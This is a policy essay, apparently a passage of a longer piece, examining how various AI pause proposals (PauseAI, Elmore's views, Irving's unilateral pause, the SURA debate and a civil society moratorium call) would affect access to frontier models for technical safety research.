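Elmore thinks it is reckless to delay a pause until the last moment, which she compared to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake just before the edge. She told The Inside View that anyone who knew where the edge was would already have solved much of the problem. She also wanted campaigners to start early because governments are slow.

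In the Future of Life Institute interview, she added that a late pause would be fragile because people go on improving algorithms and plenty of computing power lies outside the big companies. A pause that begins well short of the danger can survive some cheating, but if it begins at the last safe moment, one group that breaks the rules might be able to build the dangerous model. She would rather have that safety margin than a slightly better model for researchers to study.

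She also argued that the extra models would not be worth much, because if researchers can learn so little from the earlier ones, there is little reason to expect the last one before the pause to be so valuable. This doesn't quite follow, since some dangerous behaviour might appear only near the threshold. But her point about the cliff seems right, and it resembles the difficulty with PauseAI's approved training runs. A surgical pause works only if somebody can measure how close a model is to being dangerous, and researchers are still trying to learn how to do that.

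### If existing models are not enough

Elmore did leave room for one new model, telling Docker that if people had exhausted every other avenue of safety research, an international body comparable to CERN might build the next model for that purpose alone. She had in mind a long wait, perhaps even a century, and said she would feel much better about going ahead if humanity then chose to take the risk in a truly representative vote. Her first condition, that researchers have run out of alternatives, differs from PauseAI's test, under which the agency would ask whether anyone could assure the model's safety.

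Elmore was also prepared for the answer to be no. If researchers can make these systems safe only by building them and seeing what happens, she said, that may be an admission that they are too dangerous to build. Belrose's objection that research on existing models will not be enough does not refute this part of her position, because she could accept it and conclude that nobody should build the next model.

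PauseAI's proposal depends more on this last claim than on her optimism about research. If researchers studied GPT-4 for fifty years and learned nothing useful, the ban would stay in force, as intended. The proposal also depends on researchers being free to work on existing models, because otherwise the pause could never end.

The proposal does not strictly require existing models to be enough for safety research, but PauseAI's public case relies on the hope that they are. Meindertsma defends the pause as reversible and wants to buy time for safety researchers, and neither argument is worth much unless those researchers have a fair chance of succeeding. If they do not, "stop" would be more accurate than "pause". Elmore told The Inside View that she had asked Alexander to list her under "stop", given how he had divided the positions, although she still prefers to say "pause".

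Belrose's question about how much people can learn from existing models becomes more urgent if the pause cannot last. PauseAI estimates that private groups could not secretly gather enough hardware to build human-level AI for at least a decade after the big companies became able to do so. In 2023, Alexander experimented with a forecasting tool and found that even drastic limits on computing power delayed advanced AI by only about thirty years. If either figure is roughly right, researchers have a deadline, and a developer that refuses to build the next model only changes who builds it.

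## PauseAI US's cautious support for technical safety work, 2025 and 2026

In 2026 PauseAI US held a conference in Washington called PauseCon, where it trained volunteers to lobby Congress. One of the talking points it gave them was "We cautiously support some technical safety work." An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who attended in a personal capacity, published the line in an enthusiastic account of the event.

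By his account, PauseAI US also told volunteers that it does not work with the AI companies, because work inside them is "too vulnerable to industry capture". A congressional staffer asked one group about its dealings with the companies, and the official answer was that it had none. Volunteers asked Congress for, among other things, a treaty to halt frontier development and public statements on the risk of extinction. He lists no request for research funding or for a research exemption in the treaty.

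The line on safety work describes what PauseAI US is willing to endorse today, not what the law would allow during a pause. A campaign can decline to endorse research without wanting to ban it, so the line is compatible with the exemption for safety research that Elmore accepted in 2024. It also doesn't settle whether anyone could fine-tune a frontier model during a pause.

### The argument over "cautiously"

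In the comments on his account, readers argued about why a group so worried about AI would be cautious about making it safer. The MIRI employee gave two reasons, as he understood them. Some work that people call safety research makes models more capable, and some depends so heavily on the companies for computing power and model access that they can influence it. He did not wholly endorse this view but thought it was reasonable, and true of at least some of the work.

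He also said he was making an informed guess and could not speak for PauseAI US's leaders. His guess about industry capture is well supported, because the organisation gave volunteers that reason for avoiding the companies and he only extended it to research. His other reason fits what Elmore said in 2024 about research that also earns the companies billions of dollars.

One commenter called cautious support "insane" and argued that people who weigh alignment against capabilities as if they were equal concerns have misjudged the situation. In the commenter's view, many AI researchers deny that there is any serious risk and will keep building more capable systems whatever the worried minority does, and cheaper hardware makes this easier every year. A safety researcher who drops a project because it might speed up AI therefore delays the danger very little and may deprive the world of a method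 it needs. The commenter wrote that only an international agreement could stop development and that individual restraint does nothing to bring one about.

The MIRI employee replied that he supports many kinds of alignment work, including kinds he expects to fail. He thought much interpretability work advances capabilities very little, and that it is probably worth doing even if some of the results help people train smarter models. He objected to some projects because he thought they aimed at the wrong thing, such as Elon Musk's plan for an AI that seeks truth, and to others because they used the name "alignment" for something else, such as making a chatbot avoid a politicised subject. He was most opposed to automating AI research, because he thought it would bring the danger closer and do little for alignment.

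The critic answered that the first two examples are bad alignment research, which is a fair point, since neither does much to make models more capable. Their real disagreement is over automated research.

Much of the critic's argument assumes that other people will build more capable models anyway, so it would not apply during a pause enforced by treaty. A safety method that also made training cheaper would be a bigger problem then than it is now, because it would make secret violations easier. But the world would also need alignment research more, since the pause could not end without it. A supporter of PauseAI could reasonably be cautious about this research today and want governments to spend heavily on it during a pause. PauseAI US has not said whether it takes that view.

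Another comment in the discussion suggested that PauseAI US might instead be cautious because capabilities are so far ahead that researchers probably could not solve alignment in time, even with far more money. If so, a pause would remove the reason for caution by giving researchers the time they need.

### Who could study the models

Researchers need access to a frontier model as well as permission to study it. Companies hold the weights of most leading models, so what outsiders can do depends on what the companies offer. Anyone with an account can question a commercial chatbot, which is enough for many evaluations. Some companies also sell fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies examples and then uses the altered model without receiving its weights. Interpretability researchers need the weights, or at least a record of the model's internal activity, and outsiders can rarely get either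 for the strongest models.

Computing power is a further obstacle. Even if a university received the weights of a model with a trillion parameters, it would need 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load them at one byte per parameter. Fine-tuning all the weights by a standard method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or about 200 chips, because the computer also has to track how each weight has been changing. Methods that train only a small addition to the model use less memory, but the researchers would still need a sizeable cluster, and during a pause they might need licences for the chips.

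A pause that stopped only training would leave outside researchers with roughly the access they have now. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue, the supporter of a pause says that the AIs people already use could keep running while the training of new ones slowed down. Researchers could then keep querying commercial models, but they would lose access to any model that a regulator also withdrew from sale.

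Elmore advises people not to work at the AI companies. This fits PauseAI US's worry about capture, since an employee who depends on one company for salary, computing power and access has reasons not to embarrass it. But if everyone who shared her concerns followed this advice, none of them would have access to the leading models when a pause began. Only people who had seen less reason to leave would have it. Those outside the companies could still study models with publicly downloadable weights, as well as small models, which Elmore thinks researchers should understand first.

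A treaty could solve this by giving outsiders a right of access, but PauseAI has not proposed such a right. It also has not said who would do the research during a pause. Company staff, university groups or government institutes could do it, and each would need different rules. Elmore's CERN-like body would not fill this role, because its job would be to build the next model.

PauseAI US comes closest to an answer by supporting the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a US Department of Energy testing programme, which could make them hand over a model's weights. PauseAI US presented it to volunteers as a compromise for offices that would not support a treaty. According to the MIRI employee, the bill had been stuck in the Senate Commerce Committee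 for some time, and some people at the conference thought its main purpose was to send a message. Even if Congress passed it, the weights would go to government testers, and university researchers would get access only if the department chose to involve them.

Others want to place outside testers inside the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked AI firms to accept such evaluators, as part of a plan to slow the growth of capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". McKay (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of*, writes that none of the plan's three steps would slow development much on its own. The same month, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent testing organisations, published a letter with more than 200 signatures on the minimum conditions for such work. According to Pielemeier (2026),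 in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, the letter's signatories want those conditions standardised and enforced.

That demand partly meets PauseAI US's concern, because evaluators with a legal right to be there are harder to pressure than evaluators who are there by invitation. But their job is to find out whether a model is dangerous. Learning how to make it safe may take years of experiments on the weights, and a right to test a model does not necessarily include a right to alter it.

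### Safety research in other pause plans

The access problem mostly disappears if a company pauses voluntarily and its own staff do the research. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving imagines such a pause, in which a leading company announces that it has stopped capabilities research. The company might halt only its frontier training runs, or its smaller capabilities experiments as well. It would define the pause around its existing teams, then work with other companies and countries to strengthen the definition. During the pause, its staff would move to alignment and product work instead of losing their jobs. If nobody followed, the company would resume training.

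Irving's plan is much more favorable to safety research than PauseAI's written proposal. Researchers would already have the weights and chips, would gain colleagues, and would not have to ask an agency whether fine-tuning counts as training. But the company would decide for itself what counts as alignment, which is what PauseAI US distrusts. The product work is also a problem from PauseAI's point of view, because better tools can make a finished model more powerful without further training.

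Irving was answering Scott Alexander, whose essay *Against SURA* started a long argument in the autumn of 2026. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, explains it as advice that people at a frontier company should leave at once, and tell the media and governments why, if they think their employer is recklessly building something that could end the world. This goes further than Elmore's advice not to work there.

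Alexander opposes making SURA the main strategy but still supports a pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, attacks the essay at length but reports that Alexander supports campaigning for a global pause, which he calls Plan A. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes a reply to Buterin in which Alexander's first preference is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the companies that take alignment most seriously.

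The dispute is mainly about what he would accept if both failed. In Buterin's hostile summary of Plan C, the more careful companies would build very powerful AI as far ahead of their rivals as they could. They would then use that lead to make it safer, and release it "at the last possible moment" before a less careful company overtook them.

A global pause might give alignment researchers decades, but only with models that existed when it began, while Plan C would give them perhaps a few months with models close to superintelligence. Plan C is also more dangerous than Alexander's surgical pause of 2023, because developers would build dangerous AI before studying it, and a serious mistake in the laboratory could come before any of the safety work. Buterin objects that the plan amounts to an openly nationalistic race, because in both cases people who trust themselves decide to build the dangerous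 system first. For safety research, Plan C makes sense only if the last models before superintelligence are so much more informative than today's that they justify both the danger and the loss of years of research time. Elmore doubted this in 2024, and nobody has shown it since.

Civil society groups proposed the broadest halt, calling in a joint statement on 29 September 2026 for a global moratorium on developing, deploying and selling frontier AI. They define frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm, without any limit on size or computation. Their demands to governments, companies and investors contain no exception for safety research. The full text is in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), and the Business and Human Rights Centre listed the statement under the headline *60+ civil society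 organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

Read literally, those demands would restrict that research more than PauseAI's would. Companies would have to stop deploying frontier models, so outsiders could no longer query the models, and "development" could easily include fine-tuning a model to make it less harmful. Investors would pause their financing, which also pays for the companies' safety teams. The signatories want regulators to have access to the systems they assess, and companies to disclose failed tests and serious incidents, both of which would help researchers. They would keep the moratorium until models can be certified, with working methods of containment and shutdown. Somebody would have to develop those methods during the moratorium, presumably by experimenting on the models it covers.
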